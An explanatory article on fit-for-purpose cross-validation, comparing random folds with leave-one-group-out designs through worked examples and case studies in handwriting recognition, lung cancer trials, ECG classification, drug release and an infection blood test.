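# Fit-for-purpose cross-validation: making validation data differ from training data as future data will

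## What cross-validation estimates and when it misleads

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on cases that were not used to build it. The analyst holds out part of the data, trains the model on the rest, compares its predictions with the held-out outcomes, and repeats this until every observation has been held out. Researchers in statistics and machine learning rely on it when they have no new cases to test on, which is usual.

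Standard cross-validation chooses at random which observations to hold out. This works well when future cases will resemble the existing ones, but often they will not, as when a hospital adopts a model built on other hospitals' patients. Fit-for-purpose cross-validation is a variant for such situations that makes the validation data differ from the training data in the way future data will.

### Random k-fold cross-validation and its two uses

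The standard form is random k-fold cross-validation. Suppose there are n observations, each with some inputs x (a patient's age and blood pressure, say) and an outcome y (days spent in hospital). The analyst then does the following:

1. Assign the observations at random to k parts of about equal size, called folds. Ten is a common number.
2. Set one fold aside and train the model on the other k − 1.
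3. Predict the outcomes in the fold set aside, and record a loss for each prediction. The loss is a number for how wrong the prediction was, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.
4. Do the same for every other fold, training a new model each time.
5. Average the n losses.

In symbols, the cross-validation score is

$$\hat R_{CV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, \hat f^{(-i)}(x_i)\big),$$

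where L is the loss and $\hat f^{(-i)}$ is the model trained without the fold that contains observation i.

Afterwards the analyst usually trains a final model on all n observations and reports the score as that model's expected error. This is slightly inaccurate even in good conditions. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that the score is a better estimate of the average error of models trained on many datasets from the same population than of the final model's error. They also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Models from different folds share most of their training data, so their errors are correlated, and the usual formula doesn't account for that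 correlation.

*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the cross-validation score. Risk estimation estimates the error of a model the analyst has already chosen, while model selection compares several candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score. Using the same scores for both makes the winner look better than it is, because it won partly by luck.

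Cross-validation can pick the better of two models even when it estimates their errors poorly. If both models are scored on the same held-out cases and those cases happen to be unusually noisy, both scores rise by about the same amount and the difference between them barely changes. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, showed this for a simple nonparametric setting, where the largest part of the error in a cross-validation score does not depend on the model and so cancels in a comparison. As the data grow in this setting, cross-validation reliably picks the better model while remaining uninformative about the expected error of either. Selection is harder when the models perform similarly. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) points out that the standard procedures struggle to tell the best parametric model from a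 slightly larger one that overfits a little.

### Deployment risk and the cross-validation score

Splitting data into random folds assumes that the observations are exchangeable with each other and with future cases, meaning that their order and labels carry no information and any one of them could stand in for a future one. Independent draws from a single fixed population meet this condition. Under this assumption, the loss on held-out cases is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new ones, which is why students of machine learning learn to split data at random, according to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026). When the population drifts over time, the assumption fails. The score then estimates the error under a mixture of past populations, which often differs from the population the model will be used on, according to *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation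 Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026).

A short formula shows where the bias comes from. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, describe each prediction as a task T, meaning the inputs of the case together with anything else that makes it easy or hard to predict, such as how far it lies from the nearest training observation. Deployment is the use of the finished model on new cases, and the deployment risk is the model's average loss over the tasks that arise there:

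$$R_{deploy} = E_{T \sim P_{deploy}}[L(T, f)].$$

The cross-validation score estimates an average of the same kind over a different distribution, the one that the sample and the folds create between them:

$$R_{CV} = E_{T \sim P_{CV}}[L(T, f)].$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the bias, written here for a finite list of possible tasks t:

$$R_{CV} - R_{deploy} = \sum_t L(t, f)\,\big[P_{CV}(t) - P_{deploy}(t)\big].$$

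The bias is zero when the two distributions match. It is also zero when they differ only among tasks on which the model does equally well, so a mismatch matters only if it changes how difficult the tasks are for the model. Suppose a model errs on 5% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones. If a tenth of the validation cases are hard, the estimated risk is 7%. If half the cases in deployment are hard, the deployment risk is 15%. The estimate is optimistic, meaning that it makes the model look better than it is. If the proportions were reversed, it would be pessimistic.

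A second, usually smaller source of bias is that the models inside cross-validation train on fewer observations than the final model, so they tend to do a little worse. This makes the score more pessimistic. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of a 50/50 split, where the assessment model trains on half of the data.

An analyst can rarely change the sample but can choose the folds and the weight that each validation error gets in the average (the idea behind importance weights).

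### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the population the training data came from and the population the model is used on. The usual names for these shifts depend on which part of the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, a model that predicts commuting time from distance might be trained on city residents and then applied to people in outlying villages. The villagers travel farther, but a trip of a given distance takes the same time. The model can still do badly because it had few long trips to learn from. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study how to estimate a model's error under such a shift before it is deployed. They also address the common problem that past decisions determine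 whose outcomes are recorded, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. On a database of intensive-care records, their estimator tracked the true error more closely than methods that dealt with only one of the two problems.

Outcome frequencies can also change while cases with a given outcome look the same as before, which statisticians call prior probability shift. For example, spam might grow from a tenth of someone's mail to half of it while the spam itself looks much the same. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) explains why this makes cross-validation misleading. A filter's accuracy is the share of spam it catches times the frequency of spam, plus the share of honest mail it lets through times the frequency of honest mail. This kind of shift changes accuracy by changing the frequencies, even though the two shares stay the same.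 A filter that catches 60% of spam and passes 99% of honest mail is right about 95% of the time when a tenth of the mail is spam, but about 80% of the time when half of it is.

The most difficult case is a change in the relation between the predictors and the outcome, often called concept drift. A shop might use customers' ages to predict which of them will pay in cash. Ten years later, far fewer customers of the same ages pay in cash.

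*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the last two kinds of shift for classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. In one test, the share of user requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and the precision of the answers (the share that were correct) fell to 0.753 under the old rule for when to answer. Reweighting by the exact new frequencies raised precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A change in the relation between inputs and labels was harder to repair. The inputs looked the same as before, so reweighting by inputs could not help. Fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 after a mild change, but the system lost roughly half its answers. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated system always abstained.

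If future data will have more long trips or more spam, an analyst can usually put more of them in the validation folds, because old data already contain some. The analyst can't do the same for a future change in the relation between predictors and outcome, because no old cases follow the new relation. The best available substitute is to hold out data in which the relation already differs, such as a later year or a different hospital, and hope that the next change will be of similar size.

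### A worked example with four groups

A simple case that can be solved by hand shows the effect of fold design. Suppose there are four schools with 50 pupils each, and a pupil's test score, measured from the overall average, is the sum of a school effect and individual noise. The school effects and noise terms are all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts a pupil's score as the average score of the training pupils at the same school. If the school has no pupils in the training data, the model predicts the average of the training schools' means.

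Random 10-fold cross-validation holds out 20 pupils at a time, about five from each school, and leaves about 45 per school for training. The score of a held-out pupil is the school effect plus that pupil's noise. The prediction is the same school effect plus the average noise of 45 schoolmates. The school effect cancels, and the expected squared error is the variance of what remains:

1 + 1/45 ≈ 1.02.

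The final model trains on all 50 pupils per school, so its expected error for a new pupil at one of the four schools is 1 + 1/50 = 1.02, which random folds estimate correctly.

For a pupil at a fifth school nothing cancels. The outcome contains a school effect that is absent from the training data (variance 1) and the pupil's own noise (variance 1). The prediction is the average of four school effects (variance 1/4) plus the average noise of 200 pupils (variance 1/200). The expected squared error is

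1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/200 ≈ 2.26,

more than twice what random folds report.

Leave-one-group-out cross-validation makes each fold a whole group. The analyst trains on three schools, predicts the fourth, and goes through all four in this way. The calculation is the same with three schools and 150 pupils in place of four schools and 200:

1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/150 = 2.34.

This estimate is slightly pessimistic, by about 0.09, because an average over three schools predicts a new school less reliably than an average over four. With 40 schools the difference would be negligible.

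So 1.02 and 2.34 are both sound estimates, but of different quantities. If 30% of future pupils will come from new schools, the deployment risk is 0.7 × 1.02 + 0.3 × 2.26, or about 1.39, and neither design gives that number. Reweighting the errors from random folds would not help, because every held-out pupil in those folds has schoolmates in the training data. Measuring the error for pupils at unfamiliar schools requires a different set of folds.

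The choice of folds also affects model selection. Under random folds, a model that ignores schools and predicts the overall average for everyone has an error of about 1.76, against 1.02 for the group means, so the group means appear much better. But the two models make the same prediction for a pupil at a new school, and leave-one-group-out scores them equally. Wager's cancellation does not help here, because random folds underestimate the error at new schools for the group means but not for the overall average.

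The leave-one-group-out score can vary widely from one dataset to the next, which its expected value doesn't show. Here it depends almost entirely on the effects of just four schools. If school effects follow a normal distribution, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.1 across datasets, and roughly one dataset in five gives a score below 1.2 or above 3.8. The random 10-fold score varies by only about 0.1. An analyst who chose the more stable design would choose the wrong one for new schools, and repeating the random split many times would make its score more stable without correcting it. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings. If the claim is about new people, 600 segments from 30 people are still only 30 independent units.

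The size of the gap depends on whether the model can identify the group from its inputs. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, simulated data with group effects much like these and compared random folds with folds made of whole groups. When the inputs varied freely within groups, random folds gave slightly optimistic estimates with 10 groups but not with 50. When one input took the same value for everyone in a group, as family income does within a household, the estimates from random folds were often considerably too optimistic. A flexible model can use such an input to identify the group and learn its average without having the group's label.

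They advise starting with how people will use the model. Random folds suit predictions for new members of groups already in the data, and folds made of whole groups suit predictions for new groups. More generally, they recommend that the validation data in each round resemble the new observations, and that the training data resemble the full dataset used to fit the final model. They cite a 2017 review of studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and sensors, in which more than half of the studies kept each person's data in one fold and the rest split it across folds.

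### Census workers and high-school students

This problem appeared early in machine learning, in a 1992 competition on recognizing handwritten characters. The US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organized it with census forms in mind. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that 26 organizations submitted results from more than 45 systems. The training images came from forms that 2,100 permanent Census field workers had filled in and returned. The test images came from forms that 500 high-school students had filled in as a short class exercise.

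LeCun, Jackel and colleagues report in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many competitors had error rates below 1% on validation sets they drew from the training data, but did much worse on the test. About half the systems misread more than 5% of the test digits, which students had written, while a human reader misread about 1.5%. Most participants remarked that the test characters seemed different from the training characters and harder, and one suggested a cross-validation study to check.

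Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, carried it out. He took 500 writers from each source, divided each set into ten blocks of 50, and trained the same classifier on one source or the other. The error rates on digits were as follows.

| Training digits | Tested on Census workers | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

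Grother's folds put no one's handwriting in both training and validation, which is like leaving out whole schools in the example above. Cross-validation still gave an error of 1.7%, while the error on the students' digits was 6.8%. New Census workers are exchangeable with the old ones, but students are not. Holding out groups helps estimate the error on new groups of the same kind, but gives little information about the error on groups of a different kind.

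The table is also asymmetric. A classifier trained on the students' digits did about as well on the Census workers' digits as on the students' own, which suggests that the students' writing covered most of the variety in the other set. For instance, European-style crossed sevens were far more common among the students. Kodak entered two systems that differed only in that one had extra crossed sevens in its training data, which cut the digit error from 4.7% to 4.1%.

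The difference in writers may not explain the whole gap. NIST had used different software to cut the two sets of forms into single characters, and the older program, which handled the Census workers' forms, produced 9% fewer characters, mostly because it failed where characters touched. If the lost characters were the difficult ones, the Census set was clean partly because the software had left them out. Grother called the difference in writers "only a possible conclusion". The cause matters less for choosing folds, since a change in the software between training and use is also a distribution shift.

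The best-known response was to remove the shift. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe mixing the two sources, with 30,000 training images and 5,000 public test images from each, and making sure that no writer was in both training and test. MNIST became a standard benchmark for comparing classifiers. The mixing made training and test data close to exchangeable, as a fair comparison of learning algorithms requires, but it also removed the one feature of the original contest that resembled deployment in a new population. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues were aware of the issue and wrote that recognizers should do best when tuned to the kind of data they are likely to be used on.

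A score on MNIST estimates performance on isolated digits in MNIST's own proportions. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled five-digit ZIP codes from MNIST-style images, each code in a single person's handwriting. A network that misread 0.83% of single MNIST digits got 2.99% of the ZIP codes wrong. The ZIP code error rate could not be calculated from the single-digit rate because digits occur in different proportions in ZIP codes. Treating the digits as independent and equally hard would have predicted about 4%.

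The organizers of the 1992 test had only one recommendation for potential buyers of such a system, which was to test it thoroughly on their own data in a realistic setting. Buyers who don't yet have data from that setting can try to imitate it with the data they have. Fit-for-purpose cross-validation, named in a 2021 paper on lung cancer trials, does this by making the training and validation folds differ in the way the analyst expects future data to differ from past data.

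## Lung cancer trials: leaving out one study at a time

The name "fit-for-purpose cross-validation" comes from *The Future will be Different than Today* (2021), by Lu, Fridlyand and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech and the University of Washington. They worked on biomarkers, which are measurements (here of gene activity in a tumor) that help predict which patients will respond to a drug. Biomarkers that do well in past trials often fail in new ones because the new trials enroll different patients, define the disease differently or measure the genes with a different assay. They recommended building such differences into the folds.

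Lu and colleagues wrote that the idea was "not a brand new concept" and cited two earlier cancer studies that had used it. Machine learning researchers were already doing something similar with data from several sources. Geras and Sutton, in a 2013 paper quoted in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016), called it common to arrange cross-validation by source. Lu and colleagues added the name and a general rule, and leaving out one study at a time is one way to apply that rule.

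### The atezolizumab cohorts

Atezolizumab is an antibody that blocks PD-L1, a protein that tumors use to suppress immune attacks. Lu and colleagues wanted to use gene activity measured before treatment to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to it, meaning that their tumors would shrink substantially or disappear. They had four past cohorts from three trials, and used one arm of a fourth trial, IMpower131, as the "future" trial.

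| Cohort | Patients | Earlier chemotherapy | Cancer type | Given with atezolizumab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPLAR | 144 | yes | any | nothing |
| OAK | 613 | yes | any | nothing |
| IMpower150, first arm | 402 | no | nonsquamous | chemotherapy |
| IMpower150, second arm | 400 | no | nonsquamous | chemotherapy and bevacizumab |
| IMpower131 ("future") | 325 | no | squamous | chemotherapy |

Squamous and nonsquamous are the two main classes of non-small cell lung cancer. According to the main text, Lu and colleagues used the IMpower131 arm of 325 patients who received the chemotherapy drug nab-paclitaxel, but according to the appendix, they used the arm of 338 who received paclitaxel, 320 of whom had complete data. Both arms enrolled the same kind of patient, so the discrepancy probably matters little. Of the 1,559 patients in the four past cohorts, 1,179 had complete data.

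Leave-one-study-out cross-validation went as follows:

1. Hold out one of the four cohorts.
2. Train a model on the other three, using a further round of cross-validation inside the training data to choose its settings.
3. Predict each held-out patient's probability of response.
4. Divide the patients into biomarker-high and biomarker-low groups at the median predicted probability, and subtract the response rate of the low group from that of the high group.
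5. Repeat for the other cohorts and average the four differences.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues did the same with four random folds, each containing patients from every cohort. They then trained on all four cohorts and calculated the difference in response rates in IMpower131, whose outcomes they had by then. They tried the lasso (a regression that drops most of its inputs) and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting.

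| Model | Random 4-fold | Leave-one-study-out | IMpower131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

A company that used random folds to plan its next trial would have expected the lasso to identify a group whose response rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of the other patients. The actual difference was 13 points, and leave-one-study-out estimated 18. Random folds also ranked the three models in the reverse of their actual order. Results for AUC and classification accuracy showed the same pattern.

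The true values are uncertain. With about 160 patients in each half of IMpower131, the standard error of the lasso's difference is about 0.055, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.24. The leave-one-study-out estimate falls inside this interval, and the random-fold estimate falls well outside it. For gradient boosting, the leave-one-study-out estimate of 0.15 is also too high for sampling error in the trial alone to explain.

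### Why the random folds were so far off

Lu and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to the training "context". This can happen when response rates differ between cohorts. About half of the IMpower131 patients responded, compared with about a third of patients in the past cohorts. Patients who receive atezolizumab alone after chemotherapy has failed respond much less often than those who receive it with their first chemotherapy.

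Suppose the response rate is 15% in the cohorts that got the drug alone and 50% in the cohorts that got it with chemotherapy, and the two kinds of cohort are equally large. Suppose also that a model can distinguish the two kinds of cohort but can't predict who will respond within either. Under random folds, the model puts all the combination patients in the high group, so the difference in response rates is 0.35. Everyone in a single new trial gets the same treatment, so the model is useless there and the difference is zero. Leave-one-study-out also gives zero, because all the patients in a validation fold come from one cohort.

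The models in the case study could have identified cohorts from their inputs, which included each patient's country and the activity of up to 56,494 genes. Gene activity differs between squamous and nonsquamous tumors. Lu and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap came from models identifying cohorts. They warned that some common alternatives may also overestimate performance, such as correcting the pooled data for differences between laboratory batches, or cross-validating within each study and combining the results.

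### The simulation

Lu and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which the optimism had a different cause. Each run had four past trials and one future trial, with 500 patients in each. A hidden biological factor X, drawn from a standard normal distribution, determined the outcome. For a continuous outcome,

$$Y = \beta X + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is standard normal noise. For a binary outcome, the probability of response was $e^{\beta X}/(1+e^{\beta X})$. The models did not have access to X. Their inputs were 30 candidate biomarkers and 300 columns of pure noise. In each trial a random 15 of the 30 biomarkers had correlation ρ with X and the other 15 had none, to imitate trials that use different assays or measure different genes. In one run, a single biomarker was informative in all five trials, while 13 were informative in exactly three.

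Random folds mislead here. Suppose a biomarker happens to be informative in three of the four past trials. A model trained on the pooled data gives it substantial weight. Under random folds, the validation patients come from the same four trials, so the biomarker is informative for about three quarters of them. In the future trial, it has only a one-half chance of being informative. Holding out a whole trial reproduces that chance, because each trial drew its informative biomarkers independently of the others.

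Random folds overestimated performance more when Lu and colleagues made fewer biomarkers informative in each trial. For example, if 5 of 30 biomarkers are informative, a biomarker that is informative in one trial has a one-in-six chance of being informative in the next, compared with one in two if 15 are. Random folds also overestimated more when ρ was higher, since a model then gains more from the informative biomarkers and loses more when these change. Leave-one-study-out estimates stayed close to the true performance in all these settings, for both kinds of outcome and all three models.

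The design of the simulation made this agreement very likely. The future trial's biomarkers were drawn by the same random procedure as those of the past trials, so all five trials were exchangeable, and leave-one-study-out is nearly unbiased for a new group exchangeable with the old ones. The simulation shows how large the error from random folds can get, but simulated data cannot settle whether a real future trial differs from past trials only as much as they differ from each other.

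### Near twins in the training data

In the case study, the future trial probably differed more from the training data than the held-out studies did. Lu and colleagues counted two arms of IMpower150 as two studies, so when they held out one arm, the other stayed in the training data. The trial assigned patients to its arms at random, at the same 240 sites in 26 countries (Socinski, Jotte and Reck, 2018, *Atezolizumab First Line*). The two groups therefore differed only by chance and in whether they received bevacizumab.

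POPLAR and OAK were also closely related. Both gave atezolizumab alone to patients whose cancer had progressed after platinum chemotherapy, and OAK began recruiting in the month POPLAR stopped, as *C-reactive protein reduction post treatment is associated with improved survival* reports. So every held-out cohort closely resembled one of the training cohorts. IMpower131 did not closely resemble any earlier cohort, because none consisted of previously untreated patients with squamous cancer. This is a likely reason why leave-one-study-out was too optimistic for all three models, even though training on three cohorts instead of four should, if anything, have made it slightly pessimistic.

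Holding out both arms of IMpower150 together would have better imitated a new trial, but it would have left only 757 of the 1,559 patients for training, and all 757 received atezolizumab alone.

The relation between gene activity and response may have changed as well. Jotte, Cappuzzo and colleagues (2020), in *Atezolizumab in Combination With Carboplatin and Nab-Paclitaxel in Advanced Squamous NSCLC (IMpower131)*, reported that 49.7% of patients responded to atezolizumab with chemotherapy and 41.0% to the same chemotherapy alone. Most responses to the combination might therefore have occurred without atezolizumab, and a biomarker for these responses has to predict response to chemotherapy. The atezolizumab arms of POPLAR and OAK contain no information about response to chemotherapy.

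Lu and colleagues suggested handling foreseeable shifts by simulating pseudo-data with the expected shift and including them in the cross-validation, but they did not try this. IMpower131 would have been a natural test, since its protocol fixed the cancer type and the treatment in advance. However, the analyst would have to specify how gene activity relates to response in the new setting. If that were known, there would be little need for the exercise, and otherwise the estimate would mostly reflect the analyst's assumption.

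Part of the shift could have come from real patients. *Update in Immunotherapy for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports that OAK enrolled patients regardless of tumor type. An analyst could therefore train on nonsquamous patients and validate on OAK's squamous ones. This would reproduce the change in cancer type but not in treatment.

### A wider test on electrocardiograms

The case study's largest weakness is that it has only one future trial. As in the example with four schools, a score from so few groups can vary widely, so one close estimate could easily be luck. A better test repeats the whole comparison several times, treating a different trial as the future one each time.

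Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, used 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Each source in turn stood in for future data. They trained models to recognize heart conditions on the other four sources and estimated the AUC in two ways, with four random folds and with each source as a fold. They measured the actual AUC on the fifth source. The table gives the error of each estimate (estimated AUC minus actual AUC), with the AUC averaged over the diagnoses. A positive error means the estimate was too optimistic.

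| Model | Random folds: mean error | Random folds: SD | Leave-one-source-out: mean error | Leave-one-source-out: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | 0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer neural network | 0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.026 |

Random folds gave overly optimistic estimates for every model, and leaving out whole sources brought the average error close to zero. The estimates that left out sources usually varied more, but their overall error, which combines bias and variability, was lower for all four models. The same held for a second way of averaging the AUC. Hospitals with data from only one source can't leave sources out. In a separate experiment, Leinonen and colleagues cross-validated within a single source and tested on the others, and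 the estimates were too high on average in 39 of 40 combinations of source, model and measure.

A single estimate can be far off even when the average error is near zero. The residual network's errors had a standard deviation of 0.137, which is large on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages are uncertain too, because there are only five sources and their training sets overlap. Leaving out a source can also give estimates that are too low, as it did for the transformer, because the validation models train on one source fewer than the final model. Adding folds doesn't help with this, since each new fold would require a new source.

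Unlike Lu and colleagues, Leinonen and colleagues merged databases that shared an origin into one source. They did this with two German databases, and with two from the same Chinese competition. As a result, no held-out source had an obviously related dataset in the training data, which may partly explain why their estimates were not optimistic in the way the lung cancer estimates were.

### Internal-external cross-validation

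Medical statisticians call leave-one-group-out cross-validation "internal-external cross-validation". It is internal because all the data go into building the model, but each validation step resembles a test at an external site. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) advise leaving out each cluster (a hospital, region or study) in turn, repeating every model-building step on the rest, and reporting the result for the omitted cluster with a confidence interval.

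So far this is the procedure that Lu and colleagues used. The difference is in what the analyst reports. Lu and colleagues plotted a point for each cohort but compared the average with the truth. Collins and colleagues recommend a forest plot, which shows the estimate and interval for every cluster, and then a random-effects meta-analysis. This treats the performance measured in cluster j as

$$\hat\theta_j = \mu + u_j + e_j,$$

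where μ is the average performance over all clusters of this kind, $u_j$ is the true departure of cluster j from that average, and $e_j$ is sampling error. The standard deviation of the departures, τ, measures how much performance really varies from place to place. With more clusters the analyst can estimate μ more precisely, but τ does not shrink.

A hospital considering the model needs both the average AUC and τ. If the average is 0.75 and τ is 0.01, a new hospital can expect an AUC between about 0.73 and 0.77. With the same average but a τ of 0.08, the range is about 0.59 to 0.91, and the model might be nearly worthless at that hospital.

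Steyerberg argued in *Validation in prediction research* that in very large datasets, average performance is less interesting than how performance varies between settings. With more than 100,000 events and fewer than 100 predictors, a model hardly overfits, so even its performance on the training data is a good estimate of the average, but the variation between settings remains unknown.

Collins and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts deterioration in adults with covid-19. Its developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK and held out each region in turn. The AUC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77, with a pooled estimate of 0.76. This is good evidence that the model would do about as well in another part of the UK, but little evidence of how well it would do in other countries or with later variants of the virus.

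When a model does badly in one cluster, Collins and colleagues suggest looking for the reason, which they say could lead to dropping the cluster and developing a new model. That seems right if the cluster's data are faulty. But if the cluster is only unusual, dropping it makes the estimated spread too narrow, because the next hospital may be unusual in the same way.

This kind of validation was uncommon a decade ago. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis*, a 2014 review, found that of 15 articles that built models from pooled studies, four did no validation and nine validated only within the development data. It is now routinely recommended, and researchers apply it to clusters of very different kinds and numbers. *Developing clinical prediction models* describes HIV models validated by leaving out one of three African countries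 at a time. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* (2026) used Norway's four health regions and a fifth cluster for private hospitals. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a heart failure study of 871,687 people in 225 general practices. An estimate of spread from three countries is very rough, while one from 225 practices can be quite precise, but it describes only variation between English general practices.

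### Drug release in 113 studies

The lung cancer models still had some predictive value in a new trial, at least for the lasso. In other fields, leaving out whole studies has removed all of it. Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Information Limits of In Vitro Drug Release*, analyzed published experiments on microparticles made of PLGA, a biodegradable polymer that releases a drug slowly after injection. Their dataset had 321 formulations of 89 drugs from 113 studies. They used 15 properties of each formulation, such as particle size and drug loading, to predict three quantities. Two of these, n and K, describe the early part of the release curve,

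$$\frac{M_t}{M_\infty} = K t^n,$$

where the left-hand side is the fraction of the drug released by time t. The third was the burst, the fraction released in the first 24 hours.

They measured performance by R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. A perfect model scores 1, one that does as well as predicting the mean scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Their first design kept each formulation in one fold. Since the dataset had one row per formulation, this amounted to random 10-fold cross-validation, and formulations from the same study could be in both the training and validation data. Their second design left out one study at a time.

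| Quantity | R-squared, random folds | R-squared, leave-one-study-out | Typical error, random folds | Typical error, leave-one-study-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.156 | −0.061 | 0.420 | 0.498 |
| K | 0.169 | −0.040 | 0.185 | 0.179 |
| Burst | 0.100 | −0.180 | 0.186 | 0.245 |

The typical error is the root mean squared error. All three values fell below zero when studies were left out, so the model did worse than a constant guess for a laboratory whose work was not in the data.

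The row for K is inconsistent. The squared error fell slightly, which on a fixed set of formulations always raises R-squared, yet R-squared dropped from 0.169 to −0.040. The two designs may have used different sets of formulations or calculated R-squared differently. Recalculating R-squared from the reported errors and the overall spread of each quantity gives about −0.18 for n and −0.55 for the burst, which agrees with the conclusion, but about +0.22 for K. The result for K is therefore doubtful, while those for n and the burst look sound.

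To check that the negative values did not come from a coding mistake, Sharma and colleagues created an artificial outcome that was an exact linear function of the inputs. Both designs recovered it almost perfectly. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among studies with at least two formulations, differences between studies accounted for 70% of the variation in n, 64% in K and 46% in the burst. The share was 50% in the schools example, where random folds were also far too optimistic about new groups.

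Unusual inputs do not seem to explain the failure. Nearly all the formulations (297 of 300 for n and K) were within the normal range of the data, and the model's errors had little relation to how unusual a formulation was. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have proven, that the cause is missing information. Laboratories differ in how fast they remove the solvent, how hard they stir and how porous their particles are, and published papers seldom give these details in usable form. If they are right, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome differs from one laboratory to the next, and a more flexible model would not help.

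A plain random forest reached an R-squared of 0.338 for n under random folds, about twice the score of the main model, which combines several methods. Sharma and colleagues did not report a leave-one-study-out result for the forest, so it is unclear whether its higher score came from learning more about drug release or from recognizing studies better.

The covid-19 researchers could measure performance within each region, but Sharma and colleagues had fewer than three formulations per study on average, too few to measure performance well within each study. They instead pooled the predictions from all 113 studies and calculated one R-squared. By this measure, the model fails on average, but it may still work for some laboratories.

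The negative scores apply to a laboratory that trains its model on the published literature alone. A laboratory that has already tested some formulations could add its results to the training data, and the model would then be predicting new formulations from a group already in that data. Random folds are closer to that situation, but they would give a fair estimate only if the laboratory had tested about as many formulations as the typical study in the dataset.

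## A blood test for infection: comparing two fold designs on unseen studies

In the studies of lung cancer and electrocardiograms, the choice of folds changed the estimate of how well a model would do. It can also change which model and settings are selected, such as how strongly to penalize complexity. A team from Stanford University and Inflammatix, a California diagnostics company, examined both effects while developing a blood test for infection.

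Doctors often have to decide on antibiotics before they know whether a patient has a bacterial infection. Laboratory cultures are slow and find nothing in roughly 40–60% of patients hospitalized for acute infections and sepsis. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* (Mayhew, Buturovic and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier based on the patient's immune response instead. It uses the activity in the blood of 29 genes, which the group had selected in earlier work, to estimate the probabilities of bacterial infection, viral infection and inflammation without infection.

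### Eighteen studies with different patients

The training data were 1,069 blood samples from 18 studies in ten countries. Mayhew and colleagues used the healthy people in each study to put the measurements on a common scale, but differences between the studies remained visible.

In 11 of the 18 studies, which supplied 666 of the samples, every patient had the same diagnosis. All 228 samples from a British sepsis study were bacterial, and all 104 from an American outpatient study were viral. As in the lung cancer example, a model could therefore do well under random folds just by recognizing which study a sample came from. One study also supplied 82 samples from only 28 patients, so random folds would usually put blood from the same person in both the training and validation data.

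### Hierarchical cross-validation

Mayhew and colleagues compared random folds with leave-one-study-out by running both inside a larger cross-validation, which they called hierarchical. It worked as follows:

1. Divide the 18 studies into three outer folds with similar mixes of diagnoses, keeping each study whole.
2. Set one outer fold aside. On the other two, try many settings of a model and score each setting in two ways, with random 5-fold cross-validation and with leave-one-study-out.
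3. Take the 50 best settings according to each method, and train a model with each setting on all the data in the two remaining folds.
4. Test these models on the outer fold and compare the results with the inner scores.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside.

The score was the average of three AUCs, one for distinguishing each diagnosis from the other two. The team scored logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted trees and small neural networks this way. They tried two kinds of input: the 29 gene measurements themselves, and six averages over groups of genes that rise or fall together with infection or the risk of death.

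With both kinds of input, models scored substantially lower on the outer fold than they had under random folds, while leave-one-study-out scores changed much less. Some of the models that ranked highest under random folds did worse than guessing on the unseen studies. Leave-one-study-out led to better classifiers in most cases. These classifiers did better with the six averages than with the 29 separate measurements, probably because averaging dampens errors that affect one gene on one type of equipment.

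The evidence on estimation is stronger than the evidence on selection. Every comparison used the same three outer folds, so a result that held "in most cases" comes from at most three independent tests.

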